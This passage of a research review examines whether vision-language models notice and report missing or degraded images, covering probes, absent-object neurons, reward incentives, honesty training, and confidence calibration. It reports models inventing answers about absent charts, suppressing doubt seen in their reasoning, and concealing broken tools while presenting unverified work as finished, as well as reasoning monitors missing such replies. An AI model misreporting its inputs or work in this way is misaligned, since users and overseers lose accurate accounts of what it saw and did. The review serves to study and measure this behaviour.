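The lower bound falls as the probe detects evidence in more of the obscured pictures, because more of its other findings could then be guesses. LLaVA's published lower bound of 77.5% implies that the probe found nothing in about 69% of the obscured pictures, since 1 − 0.156 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 0.77. Qwen's lower bound was 61.0%.

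The probe had an advantage over the model because the researchers gave it a box around the right object. A model asked about the colour of a traffic light has to find the light first. To test whether the model could use the evidence, Veikherman and colleagues increased its attention to the area around the object. This corrected errors where the probe had found evidence at twice the rate of other errors, so the model could use at least some of the evidence it had left unused.

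These studies are about the contents of a picture. A model that encodes "blue" and answers "yellow" has failed to use the visual information it encoded, but it may have no signal that its view is inadequate.

### Signals that a question has no answer

Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, looked for a signal of missing evidence in Qwen3-VL-8B's activations. They made 702 pairs of simulated physics videos. One video in each pair shows how an event ends, while in the other a wall hides the outcome or the video stops before anyone could predict it. They trained probes on activations from one kind of scene and tested them on another. The best probe ranked an unanswerable video above an answerable one 91% of the time.

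They also computed a direction from the difference between the two kinds of activations, then added or subtracted it at a single layer. In three open model families, adding it made models abstain more and subtracting it made them abstain less. This is causal evidence, which probes can't provide. However, a direction that merely makes the words "I don't know" more likely would have the same effects, so it also matters whether abstentions rise mainly on the unanswerable videos.

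The directions from videos with a hidden outcome also worked in other domains, but those from chaotic scenes mostly worked only on scenes of the same kind. The two kinds of direction were also nearly perpendicular, so the model doesn't seem to have one general signal for "this can't be answered".

*Dr. No* supports this. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation vector down into a small number of active components called features. The researchers found features that were most active when LLaVA-1.6 correctly chose "unanswerable", then strengthened three of them and weakened three associated with answering. This worked best when the question didn't fit the picture or the answer options, and less well when the right option was missing. Because the strengthened features came from cases in which the model had already declined, they may represent the decision to decline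 rather than the reason for it.

Some written reasoning gives more direct evidence of suppression. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 fabricated answers from each of several models. In 24% of its cases, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL expressed doubt in its written reasoning but left it out of its answer.

### Neurons that respond to absent things

A question can also mention something that isn't in the picture. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, looked for neurons that respond to such words. They assembled 600 pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog on a bed. For each picture, they asked one yes-or-no question that matched it and one that didn't, such as whether the dog in the meadow was lying on a bed.

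LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 95% of the questions that matched the picture but only 48% of those that contradicted it. On open questions, such as "What is the dog lying on?", it was right 88.6% of the time. The model could therefore often recognise what was in a picture and still agree with a question that contradicted it.

The researchers then examined the neurons in the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. For every neuron, they collected its activations on words for things in the picture and on words for things that weren't there, sorted each set into bins, and measured how little the two sets overlapped:

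*score = 1 − Σ √(pₖ qₖ)*.

Here *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the shares of the two sets that fall in bin *k*. A score of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Suppose a neuron is highly active for 90% of absent words and 10% of present ones. With two bins, high and low, its score is 1 − 2√0.09 = 0.4. Most of the high-scoring neurons were in the middle layers.

Kim and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so its answer was always "no" for absent words and "yes" for present ones. The neurons might therefore have been tracking the coming answer rather than the picture. But the researchers report that the neurons were also highly active when the model wrongly said "yes" about something absent, which counts against this explanation.

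To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers changed the activity of 900 of them, about 0.26% of the total. Setting their activity to zero lowered accuracy on the mismatched questions from 48.0% to 41.5%, or 39 fewer correct answers out of 600. Doubling it raised accuracy to 50.5%. Changing 900 random neurons made almost no difference, so the high-scoring neurons do affect the answer.

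But zeroing the neurons also made the model slightly more likely to say "yes" to matching questions. If "no" counts as a report of absence, *d′* fell only from 1.61 to 1.54, a change too small to distinguish from chance, while *c* rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The neurons seem to affect how readily the model says "no" more than how well it tells present things from absent ones.

### A detector outside the model

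Kim and colleagues next trained a small classifier on the activity of these neurons to flag words for things absent from the image. The classifier was 97.6% accurate for LLaVA-1.5 and at least 97% accurate for five other models. Again, they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly.

They then used the classifier to revise answers. For yes-or-no questions, the software replaced the model's answer with "no" if the classifier flagged a word in the question, and with "yes" otherwise. The "with detector" results below therefore measure only the classifier's performance. POPE's adversarial questions, also in the table, ask about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the photograph.

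| Model | Test | "No" questions: model alone | "No" questions: with detector | "Yes" questions: model alone | "Yes" questions: with detector | Overall: model alone | Overall: with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Paired pictures | 48.0% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 71.6% | 83.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE, adversarial | 68.8% | 91.5% | 90.7% | 78.2% | 79.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Paired pictures | 72.7% | 86.7% | 87.3% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 87.1% |
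| Qwen2-VL-7B | POPE, adversarial | 89.1% | 94.5% | 84.6% | 76.5% | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Paired pictures | 86.7% | 86.7% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | POPE, adversarial | 79.3% | 89.9% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 82.2% | 84.0% |

For LLaVA-1.5, the detector's accuracy on the paired pictures was 83.5%, well below 97.6%, probably because this test includes the questions the model got wrong, where a warning would be most useful. The detector still raised *d′* on this test from 1.6 to 2.0, so the neurons carry some information that the model's answers don't reflect. On POPE, all three models gained accuracy on absent objects but lost it on present ones, and Qwen2-VL became less accurate overall.

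The detector can also run while a model writes a description. When it flags a word the model has just written, the software goes back a step and makes the model choose a different one. This lowered Gemma 3's score on one measure of invented objects from 51.8 to 43.6, but LLaVA-1.5's only from 60.0 to 58.6.

In all these cases, the added module does the monitoring. It reads the model's activations, but researchers supplied the labels and the rule for changing the answer. The model never receives the detector's output as information that it could report or reason about. Such a module could still be a useful safeguard, but its success would not show that the model knows when something is absent. The only evidence that the model itself uses these neurons is the modest effect of zeroing and doubling them. Every question also came with a real picture, so these results do not show how the neurons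 respond when the image is missing.

### Errors of sight and errors of knowledge

A wrong answer about a picture may have nothing to do with vision. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, a model shown a pale tussock moth answered that the insect was native to the East Coast of North America, but the species comes from Asia and Europe. The model recognised the moth when asked about it by name, so either it hadn't learned where the species lives or it had learned the fact and failed to retrieve it.

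The researchers sorted such errors by testing four open models. They first asked whether the picture showed the named moth, building or celebrity, then repeated the question with three wrong names. A model passed only if it said "yes" to the right name and "no" to the others. If it recognised the subject but had answered the original question wrongly, they asked that question again with the name included, so "When was this actor born?" became "When was Tom Cruise born?" A model that now answered correctly had the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture, while one that failed again probably lacked it.

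Missing knowledge was usually the largest category. It accounted for 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals and about 37% of those about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. In another 13% to 21% of cases, the model knew the fact but needed the name. These shares partly reflect how the questions were selected, since the researchers had removed any that one of the models could answer from a white image.

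To simulate perception failures, they degraded images until the model no longer recognised the subject. They then trained probes on the model's activations from before it began its answer. The scores below summarise a probe's recall (the share of target cases it detects) and precision (the share of its detections that are correct).

| What the probe had to predict | Best probe (average) | Random guessing |
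|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether it fails because of image damage or because the subject is unfamiliar | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Whether it will answer correctly, once it recognises the subject | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether it lacks the fact or can't retrieve it | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The score of 97.0 is weaker evidence of awareness of poor vision than it looks, because the comparison was easy. All the pictures in one group were blurred, noisy and compressed, while those in the other were undamaged. The probe could succeed by detecting the damage, without detecting whether the model could still recognise the subject. A better comparison would include damaged pictures that the model still recognises.

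The researchers used the probes to choose a remedy for each question. GPT-5 repaired the picture, named the subject, reworded the question or supplied relevant facts, and the original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. In most settings, the largest share of the gain came when GPT-5 supplied facts, so much of the improvement reflects GPT-5's knowledge. Like the absent-word detector, the probes monitored the model from outside. The researchers warn that their categories are practical diagnoses and don't establish the true cause of each error.

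### Teaching a model to read its own state

Training can make the model itself read an internal signal. Izawa and colleagues tried this with their quantized text models, which couldn't reliably report their own state. Before training, some 4-bit models reported being quantized more often than their 16-bit versions did, but the results varied greatly between quantization methods, so these reports may reflect general deterioration more than awareness.

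The probes that succeeded where the models failed depended on changes that quantization made. At the input layer, which the researchers had not quantized, the probes did no better than chance. In later layers, the information was mainly in the direction of the activation vector, since its length alone gave at most about 60% accuracy.

The researchers then trained a small set of additional weights, shared by the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each model. All three versions received the same prompts, so only their internal states could distinguish them. Within about 600 training steps, the models named their bit-width correctly more than 90% of the time, and later reached 100%, even with wordings not seen in training. Unlike Kim and colleagues' detector, this training changed what the model itself reports.

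But the models had learned to attach labels to particular internal patterns, not to recognise quantization in general. When the researchers used a different quantization method, the 8-bit models all reported that they were 16-bit. Accuracy also dropped sharply when the researchers kept the method but changed the size of the groups of weights it processes together. Training on two methods together didn't solve the problem.

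Their writing gave them much less information. After training on text from all three versions, a model identified the source of a single passage about 38% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When it could compare passages from all three versions side by side, it picked out the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time. A patient who regains awareness by watching herself on video can also make a comparison, because she knows what a working arm looks like, but a single passage of fluent text gives a model no such standard.

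A model's failure to notice quantization doesn't imply that it can't notice a missing image. Quantization changes every computation, and the model has no record of how it worked before. But a missing image affects only one request, and the model has processed many real images in training.

The narrow training result is more relevant, because developers could easily repeat the mistake with images. A model trained to say "I can't see the picture" whenever it receives a black frame might learn only to recognise black frames. To find out, developers would have to test it on faults that were not in its training, such as a grey frame, a photograph too blurred for the question, or no image at all.

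## What makes a model report a missing image or stay silent?

When OpenAI removed the charts from a set of chart questions, the failure rates it published ranged from 9% for one model to 89% for another. Every model received questions with no image tokens, so the missing images can't explain the spread. The difference must come from how developers trained the models and from the instructions in the prompts.

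### Why guessing pays

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I can't see the image", a guess never scores lower than reporting the missing image. In the blind tests by Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5.1 got 43.8% of MicroVQA's five-option questions right, so under this scheme guessing would earn it 0.44 points per question on average, while reporting the missing image would earn it none.

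If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a model with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p − k(1 − p)*

by answering, which beats declining whenever *p* is above *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). Exams with five options sometimes deduct a quarter of a point, so that random guessing averages zero. That wouldn't deter GPT-5.1, which would still earn about 0.30 points per question from the wording alone. The penalty would have to exceed 0.78 points before declining became the better choice.

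Benchmarks that rank models by accuracy give developers the same incentive. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while GPT-5 Thinking mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and left about half the questions unanswered. Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins by two percentage points. If each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would average −0.51 and GPT-5 Thinking mini −0.04.

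These incentives are consistent with both explanations of a model's silence. If training never rewards checking for an image, a model has no incentive to learn to do it, and a model that does check can learn not to report the result. OpenAI describes the second possibility when it warns that models may learn to be overconfident "even if their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty".

### Rewarding the admission

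OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle that the model couldn't remove. In others, the tools were switched off or returned errors. In a third group, the user's request was missing important content, such as the image that a question was about.

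OpenAI tested the result on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, after removing all the charts. It classified 87% of replies from its earlier reasoning model o3 as deceptive, and 9% of replies from GPT-5 Thinking.

OpenAI defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. This definition fits a broken search tool, because a model that claims to have run a search has misdescribed what it did. When a chart is missing, calling the reply deceptive assumes that the model detected the absence, which is the question at issue.

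The improvement is also compatible with both explanations. If o3's successor already monitored its input, the new reward only had to make it more likely to report a problem. If it didn't, the reward strongly favored learning to do so. The best policy was to warn only on the impossible tasks, since a model that never warned would get no reward on those and one that always warned would fail the ordinary ones. A missing image is easy to learn to detect, because an image's hundreds of tokens are either present or absent. Success after this training therefore can't show that the model monitored its input beforehand. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

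To find out what the model learned, we would want to know how often it reports a missing chart when the chart is there, and how it handles faults that its training left out. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the chart test. AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer, offers a hint about the other faults. GPT-5 Thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. Its failure rate was about a sixth lower than o3's on AbstentionBench, and about nine tenths lower on the missing charts. AbstentionBench covers many problems that have nothing to do with missing inputs, but the gap suggests that the model learned to recognise the kinds of fault it had practised on more than it learned a general sense of when it can't answer.

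### "Only output an integer"

Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, reported that the new model invented answers about missing images much more often than its predecessors. OpenAI found that prompts with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", were part of the cause, so it reported results for strict and lenient prompts separately.

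| Published | Model | Prompts | Failure rate | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | o3 | Not separated | 87% | Replies classified as deceptive |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking | Not separated | 9% | Replies classified as deceptive |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Strict format | 34.3% | Attempts at an answer |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Lenient format | 34.1% | Attempts at an answer |
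| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Strict format | 88.8% | Attempts at an answer |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Lenient format | 54% | Attempts at an answer |

The August and December figures may not measure the same thing. OpenAI calls both deception rates, but in December it described the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer. A reply such as "No chart came through, but these values are usually around 5" attempts an answer without being deceptive. The rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 could therefore reflect worse behavior or a change in scoring, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 can be safely compared.

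In that comparison, the format explains only part of the failures. GPT-5.1 failed equally often under both kinds of prompt, so requiring an integer doesn't force a model to invent one. GPT-5.2 got 20 points worse even where the format was lenient. The strict format accounts for a further 35 points, and only in GPT-5.2.

That 35-point gap is the best evidence in OpenAI's results for suppressed reporting. The same model declined to answer 46% of the time when the prompt let it explain and 11% of the time when the prompt didn't. The two groups of prompts may contain different questions, and those that demand an integer are presumably often counting questions, which other models also rarely decline. But GPT-5.1 declined about equally often in both groups, so the questions probably aren't the main reason for the gap.

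OpenAI interprets the result as a conflict between following instructions and abstaining, in which GPT-5.2 prioritized the instructions. That would be a clear case of suppression. But a strict instruction might instead lead the model to produce a number without ever considering whether there is a chart. The model's written reasoning might show which happened, since a model that weighed the conflict should often mention the missing chart before giving its integer. OpenAI doesn't say how often GPT-5.2 did this.

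Another way to find out is to keep the format strict but include a value for failure, such as by asking for an integer, or −1 if there is no chart. If GPT-5.2 then returned −1 for most missing charts and almost never for real ones, the original format must have kept the model from reporting a judgment it could make. Including such a value would also be a sensible precaution for developers, because a program that accepts only integers can't otherwise receive a warning, however well the model monitors its input.

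In real ChatGPT traffic, the rate of deceptive replies that OpenAI measured fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.1 to 1.6% with GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 didn't become less honest across the board. When browsing tools returned errors, the two models concealed the problem about equally often, at 9.4% and 9.1%. GPT-5 Thinking did about as well with missing charts (9%) as with broken tools (11%), so a fault that produces no error message evidently doesn't have to be harder to report, at least for a model trained on it. For GPT-5.2, though, the lack of a message may be why it misses absent images more often than tool errors, which arrive as text it can read.

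### Training that taught the opposite lesson

Hong and Quan tried to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to stop inventing answers about black frames, and it ended up inventing them almost every time. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. For each reply *y*, let *r(y)* be the log of how much likelier the reply has become since training began. The method minimises

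*loss = −log σ(β [r(preferred) − r(rejected)])*,

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred reply gains likelihood relative to the rejected one. It contains no separate term for whether either reply is true of the picture.

Hong and Quan built 3,087 preference pairs from cases they had labelled as visual sycophancy, in which the model detected the black frame and was affected by it but answered anyway. In each pair, the preferred reply was the model's answer to the real photograph, and the rejected reply was its answer to the black frame. After training, accuracy on real photographs fell only slightly, from 72.1% to 71.1%, but the share of black frames for which the model invented an answer rose from 45.8% to 99.7%.

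Hong and Quan conclude that the model memorised the preferred style of text without relying more on the image. A more specific cause may be mislabelled training pairs. They chose the pairs with their earlier rule, which misclassified refusals as sycophancy. In their main test set, that rule put 72.4% of this model's cases in the sycophancy category, and the corrected rule moved 46.9 of those points to robust refusal. If the training cases were similar, about 2,000 of the 3,087 rejected replies were refusals, many of them presumably saying that the picture was black, and the training would have penalised the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

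The pairs would not have taught the model to report a black image, whichever picture was attached, because no preferred reply said the picture was black. With a black frame attached, they would have trained the model to describe a photograph it couldn't see. The preferred reply was appropriate when the photograph was attached, but then the model never practised responding correctly to a blank image.

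The result shows how easily training can remove warnings while leaving ordinary performance almost intact. Before training, the model refused to answer about more than half the black frames, so it could use the difference between a black frame and a photograph. Three passes through a few thousand pairs are unlikely to have erased that ability while lowering accuracy by only one point. The training more likely stopped the model from reporting a difference it could still detect, although Hong and Quan didn't test this by asking the trained model directly whether a picture was blank.

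Their likelihood measure is consistent with this but hard to interpret. Before training, replacing the photograph with a black frame made the most affected statement about a blank image roughly 47 times as likely per token. After training, the figure was about 8,400. The increase could mean that the model had become better at detecting the black frame, but because the measure is a ratio, it would also rise if training had made such statements extremely unlikely beside real photographs.

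A second attempt, by Hong and Quan, failed in a different way. They trained a model to prefer successful step-by-step reasoning over invented answers to the same questions. Its accuracy on complex questions rose by 24 points, but its accuracy on whether an object was present fell from 85.4% to 46.3%, as it became cautious about everything. When shown an unrelated photograph, it described things that the question implied but the photograph lacked more often than before, with the rate rising from 15.1% to 49.2%. So the extra caution didn't help the model notice when a picture didn't support the question.

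### Later tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's more recent system cards measure deception in other ways. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took conversations representative of real traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. This gives a realistic picture of common problems, but a fault as occasional as a failed upload would barely affect the totals. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses a similar method and excludes conversations that involve anything besides text. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests deception in two ways, with coding tasks and with questions that need a search tool when none is available. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

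The GPT-5.6 card contains unusually direct evidence of models noting a problem in their reasoning and not telling the user, though the evidence concerns tools, not images. OpenAI examined cases in which a monitor that read only the model's reasoning had missed a misleading reply. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised in its reasoning that its tools were unavailable, and sometimes planned to say so, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished. GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had gone through.

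OpenAI's newer models also seem to have improved on images. When Han and colleagues withheld the images from their laboratory questions, GPT-6 Astra declined to answer far more often than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic tests for what it calls input hallucinations, in which Claude misrepresents what it has been given. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set contains requests for work that needs tools Claude doesn't have, such as running code or querying a database. The other contains prompts that refer to missing material, such as an attachment that isn't there or an unfilled placeholder.

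| Model | No invented tools | No invented material |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% | 91.8% |

The two-point difference on missing material is only about ten prompts, too few to rank the models with confidence. Both models did slightly worse on tools, even though developers normally list a model's tools in its prompt.

Failure rates of 6% and 8% on missing material are far below what other researchers have found for missing images, including with Claude models. The tests are less contradictory than they appear, partly because an unfilled placeholder is a visible gap in the text, which a language model can spot as it would a missing word. A combined score can also hide a weakness in one category. If one prompt in twenty concerned a missing image and Claude failed every one, it could still score 95%.

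Every request in both of Anthropic's sets is missing something, so the results can't count as evidence of monitoring without a matching set of complete requests.

### Prompts that imply an image

The wording of a prompt can make a model less likely to report a missing image. Asadi and colleagues reran Phantom-0, their set of test questions about missing images, after adding two sentences of a kind researchers commonly use to improve accuracy. The first told the model that it was a helpful vision-language assistant, and the second read "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Mirage rates rose in all but one case, reaching 90% to 100% for most models.

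Someone might add that second sentence to stop a model from inventing details. A model that checked its input would find no visual evidence and could follow the instruction by saying so. The models behaved as if the sentence proved that an image existed, which is easier to explain if they judge whether they have an image largely from the surrounding text. That favours missing monitoring but doesn't exclude suppression, because calling the model a vision-language assistant may also make "I can't see anything" seem like a failure to do its job. Adding "if there is any" to the instruction would help separate these effects, because it keeps the role and the demand for evidence but no longer implies an image.

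A false statement about attachments had a similar effect. Putting "Number of attachments: 1" before each question sharply raised mirage rates in the API. Models normally acknowledge a missing image more often in the companies' consumer apps, but the same line raised mirage rates there to a similar level.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that the apps contain guardrails, which the false line about an attachment disables. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra supports at least the idea that apps contain guardrails. OpenAI says that its products include a standard developer prompt designed to prevent deceptive replies, and that it ran its deception tests without that prompt. If the apps of late 2025 had something similar, the models were better at reporting a missing image because an instruction reminded them that things can go wrong, and a single false line was enough to override that instruction.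 A model with reliable monitoring would report the mismatch, for instance by replying that the message lists one attachment but no image has arrived.

### Being told to guess

Telling a model that the image is missing also has an effect. In Asadi and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.1 scored lower with this notice on all three benchmarks. The notice also told the model to make its best guess from its knowledge and give its reason.

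The subject categories on MMMU-Pro split 23 to 5. If the notice made no difference and the categories were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 tries. So the effect is probably real, at least for this model.

Asadi and colleagues infer that models operate in two modes. In "guess mode", the model treats the image as missing and reasons cautiously from the text of the question. In "mirage mode", it behaves as though it had an image and builds a plausible account of what the image shows, which lets it pick up hidden patterns in the benchmark that careful guessing misses.

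An imagined picture can't supply any new information about the real one, however. Suppose a model imagines each possible picture *v* as often as the question *q* makes it likely, then answers from what it imagined. Its overall chance of giving answer *a* is

*Σ p(v | q) p(a | v, q) = p(a | q)*,

which is what it would get from the question alone. Imagining can even lower accuracy. If the wording of a question makes pneumonia 60% likely and a normal X-ray 40% likely, a model that imagines pictures in those proportions will be right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. One that always guesses pneumonia will be right 60% of the time. An open guess should therefore do at least as well, provided the model uses everything in the text. GPT-5.1 did worse, so the guessing prompt must have led it to use the text less effectively.

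A separate mode could explain the lower accuracy, but the wording of the prompt could explain it more simply. "Best guess" may invite less effort. "Based on your knowledge" directs the model towards facts about the subject and away from clues in how the options are worded. Asking for a written reason favours answers that are easy to justify, and it is hard to justify choosing an option because it is phrased like the correct ones. The added text also contradicts the rest of the prompt, which still tells the model to answer from the image. Any of these could lower accuracy without changing whether the model detected that the image was missing.

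To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to vary the parts of the prompt separately. They could mention the missing image without asking for a guess, ask for a guess without mentioning the image, and ask for a best guess when the image is present. If only the mention of the missing image lowered accuracy, the two-mode account would look much stronger. If asking for a "best guess" lowered accuracy even with the image present, the simpler explanation would be enough.

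Whichever explanation is right, the experiment shows that benchmark designers will miss some questions that can be answered without the image if they look for them by telling a model to guess.

### Why the published rates disagree

OpenAI found invented answers in 9% of GPT-5 Thinking's replies about missing charts, while Asadi and colleagues found an average mirage rate above 60% for a group of models that included GPT-5. The rates differ partly because the first is for a single model and the second is an average across several companies' models. Asadi and colleagues also ran some GPT models with reasoning switched off, whereas OpenAI tested the version that reasons before it answers.

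The questions also differ. CharXiv's are about details of particular charts, which are hard to make up convincingly. Phantom-0 includes requests such as identifying a bird or a type of tissue, which a model can easily answer with something typical. GPT-5 Thinking had also been trained on requests with missing images, so the chart test resembled its training. Even that doesn't guarantee a low rate. GPT-5.2's was 88.8%, and o3's 87% was higher than the Phantom-0 average.

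The scoring method might raise or lower the figures. For example, the reply "I can't see the slide, but it is probably kidney" would pass on Phantom-0, where any sign of uncertainty is enough, but fail by OpenAI's December measure.

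## Does a model's stated confidence follow how much it can see?

A model that can't make out a tissue slide can answer "kidney, but I'm only 40% sure" instead of refusing or guessing confidently. This warning is useful only if the stated confidence falls when the image gets worse, and in most published tests it hardly changes.

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways. Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Token confidence is the probability, normally hidden from users, that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Some researchers instead ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree.

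### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

*ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|*,

where *nₘ* of the *n* answers fall in bin *m*.

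Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, and answers correctly for 90 of 100 clear photographs and 55 of 100 blurred ones. All 200 answers fall in the same confidence bin, where the accuracy is 72.5%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 17.5 points. But the model's confidence matches its accuracy on the clear photographs and is 35 points too high on the blurred ones, which is twice the reported ECE.

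If the model stated 72.5% for everything instead, its ECE would drop to zero, even though its confidence would be 17.5 points too low on clear photographs and 17.5 points too high on blurred ones. To detect this, researchers also measure AUROC, which here is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always states the same number scores 0.5.

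If the model stated 90% confidence for clear photographs and 55% for blurred ones, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would be 0.72. The AUROC would be below 1 because the model would state the same confidence for right and wrong answers about blurred photographs.

### Stated confidence on damaged pictures

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on pictures with increasing noise, blur or compression. On 36 easy questions, each model's average confidence was higher than its accuracy at every level of damage, and the gap widened most clearly under noise. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4 Vision correctly answered, with 95% confidence, that the sheep had an ear tag. After the researchers added noise, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual. Confidence sometimes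 fell as the damage increased. For example, Claude became less sure where a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto came from as the blur increased, though it remained overconfident.

The models refused to answer questions about some of the worst pictures, and the researchers left these refusals out of the accuracy and confidence figures. Excluding them is a sensible way to compute ECE, but it removes the cases in which a model gave its clearest warning. GPT-4 Vision refused blurred pictures more often than the other two models and was also better calibrated on the rest, but ECE captures only the second of these strengths.

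Borszukovszki and colleagues couldn't see the token probabilities of these commercial models. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared stated and token confidence on the same answers, using two small open models. The models chose from four options to identify the food in each of 100 photographs, which were damaged in six ways at three strengths. SmolVLM usually ignored the request for a number and wrote only the name of the dish. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. In the darkest photographs, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about what guessing would achieve, but its average stated confidence was still 87%.

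Token confidence usually ranked Qwen's answers much better:

| Photographs | Wrong answers out of about 100 | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strongest glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Medium darkness | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Lowest resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strongest darkness | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The figures for undamaged photographs depend on a single wrong answer, so an AUROC of 0.92 means only that 92% of the right answers had higher token confidence than that one mistake. Ferdous describes the difference between the two measures as statistically robust in four conditions, but at least three of them contain just one error. The rows with 8 or 13 errors are better evidence, and they show a difference in the same direction.

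Testing whether a model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence, as AUROC does, doesn't work for the darkest photographs. A model that performs at chance gets its right answers by luck, and even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't rank lucky guesses above unlucky ones. Confidence should still have fallen with accuracy, but accuracy fell by 77 points while stated confidence fell by 3 and token confidence by 6. Ferdous prefers AUROC to ECE, which makes sense when images are only mildly damaged, but ECE measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, so its value of 0.65 describes this failure better.

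Recalibrating the model on undamaged photographs made its calibration worse on the darkest ones. Ferdous used temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores with one constant. This cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on undamaged photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photographs, the ECE rose from 0.650 to 0.756, because the model had been slightly underconfident on undamaged photographs and the correction raised its confidence on all of them, including the dark ones. Ferdous recommends checking an image's quality before giving it to the model.

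### Token confidence in larger models

Token confidence is a number that researchers calculate from the probabilities in a model's output. If it tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, those probabilities contain information that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. That doesn't show whether the model could use the information in its reply, so it doesn't establish the claim that small models know when they are wrong but can't say so. A model that gives "ramen" a probability of 60% and "pho" 35% has split most of its probability between two answers, but nothing in the model need represent the doubt or its cause. A dark photograph and an unusual dish could lower token confidence equally.

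In a companion paper, Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, repeated the comparison with a larger model and with compressed 4-bit versions.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, full precision | 90.4% | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, 4-bit | 88.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 4-bit | 93.5% | 0.69 | 0.98 |

Ferdous concludes that the gap between what a model knows and what it states widens with size. The gap does grow from 0.19 in the smaller 4-bit model to 0.29 in the larger one. But the small model has a gap of 0.39 at full precision, so the widening may only reflect harm that compression did to the small model's token confidence. Testing the larger model at full precision would help settle this.

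The small full-precision model also shows that ECE can be misleading. Its stated confidence was almost useless for ranking, yet it had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 for its token confidence.

The larger model's token confidence followed the quality of the photographs. Ferdous set a confidence threshold at which the model answered 90% of the undamaged photographs, then applied the same threshold to the damaged ones. The model answered only 39% of the darkest photographs and 44% of those with the strongest glare, and all of those answers were right. However, no errors in 39 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The small 4-bit model answered 65% of the photographs with the strongest glare and got nearly a fifth of those answers wrong.

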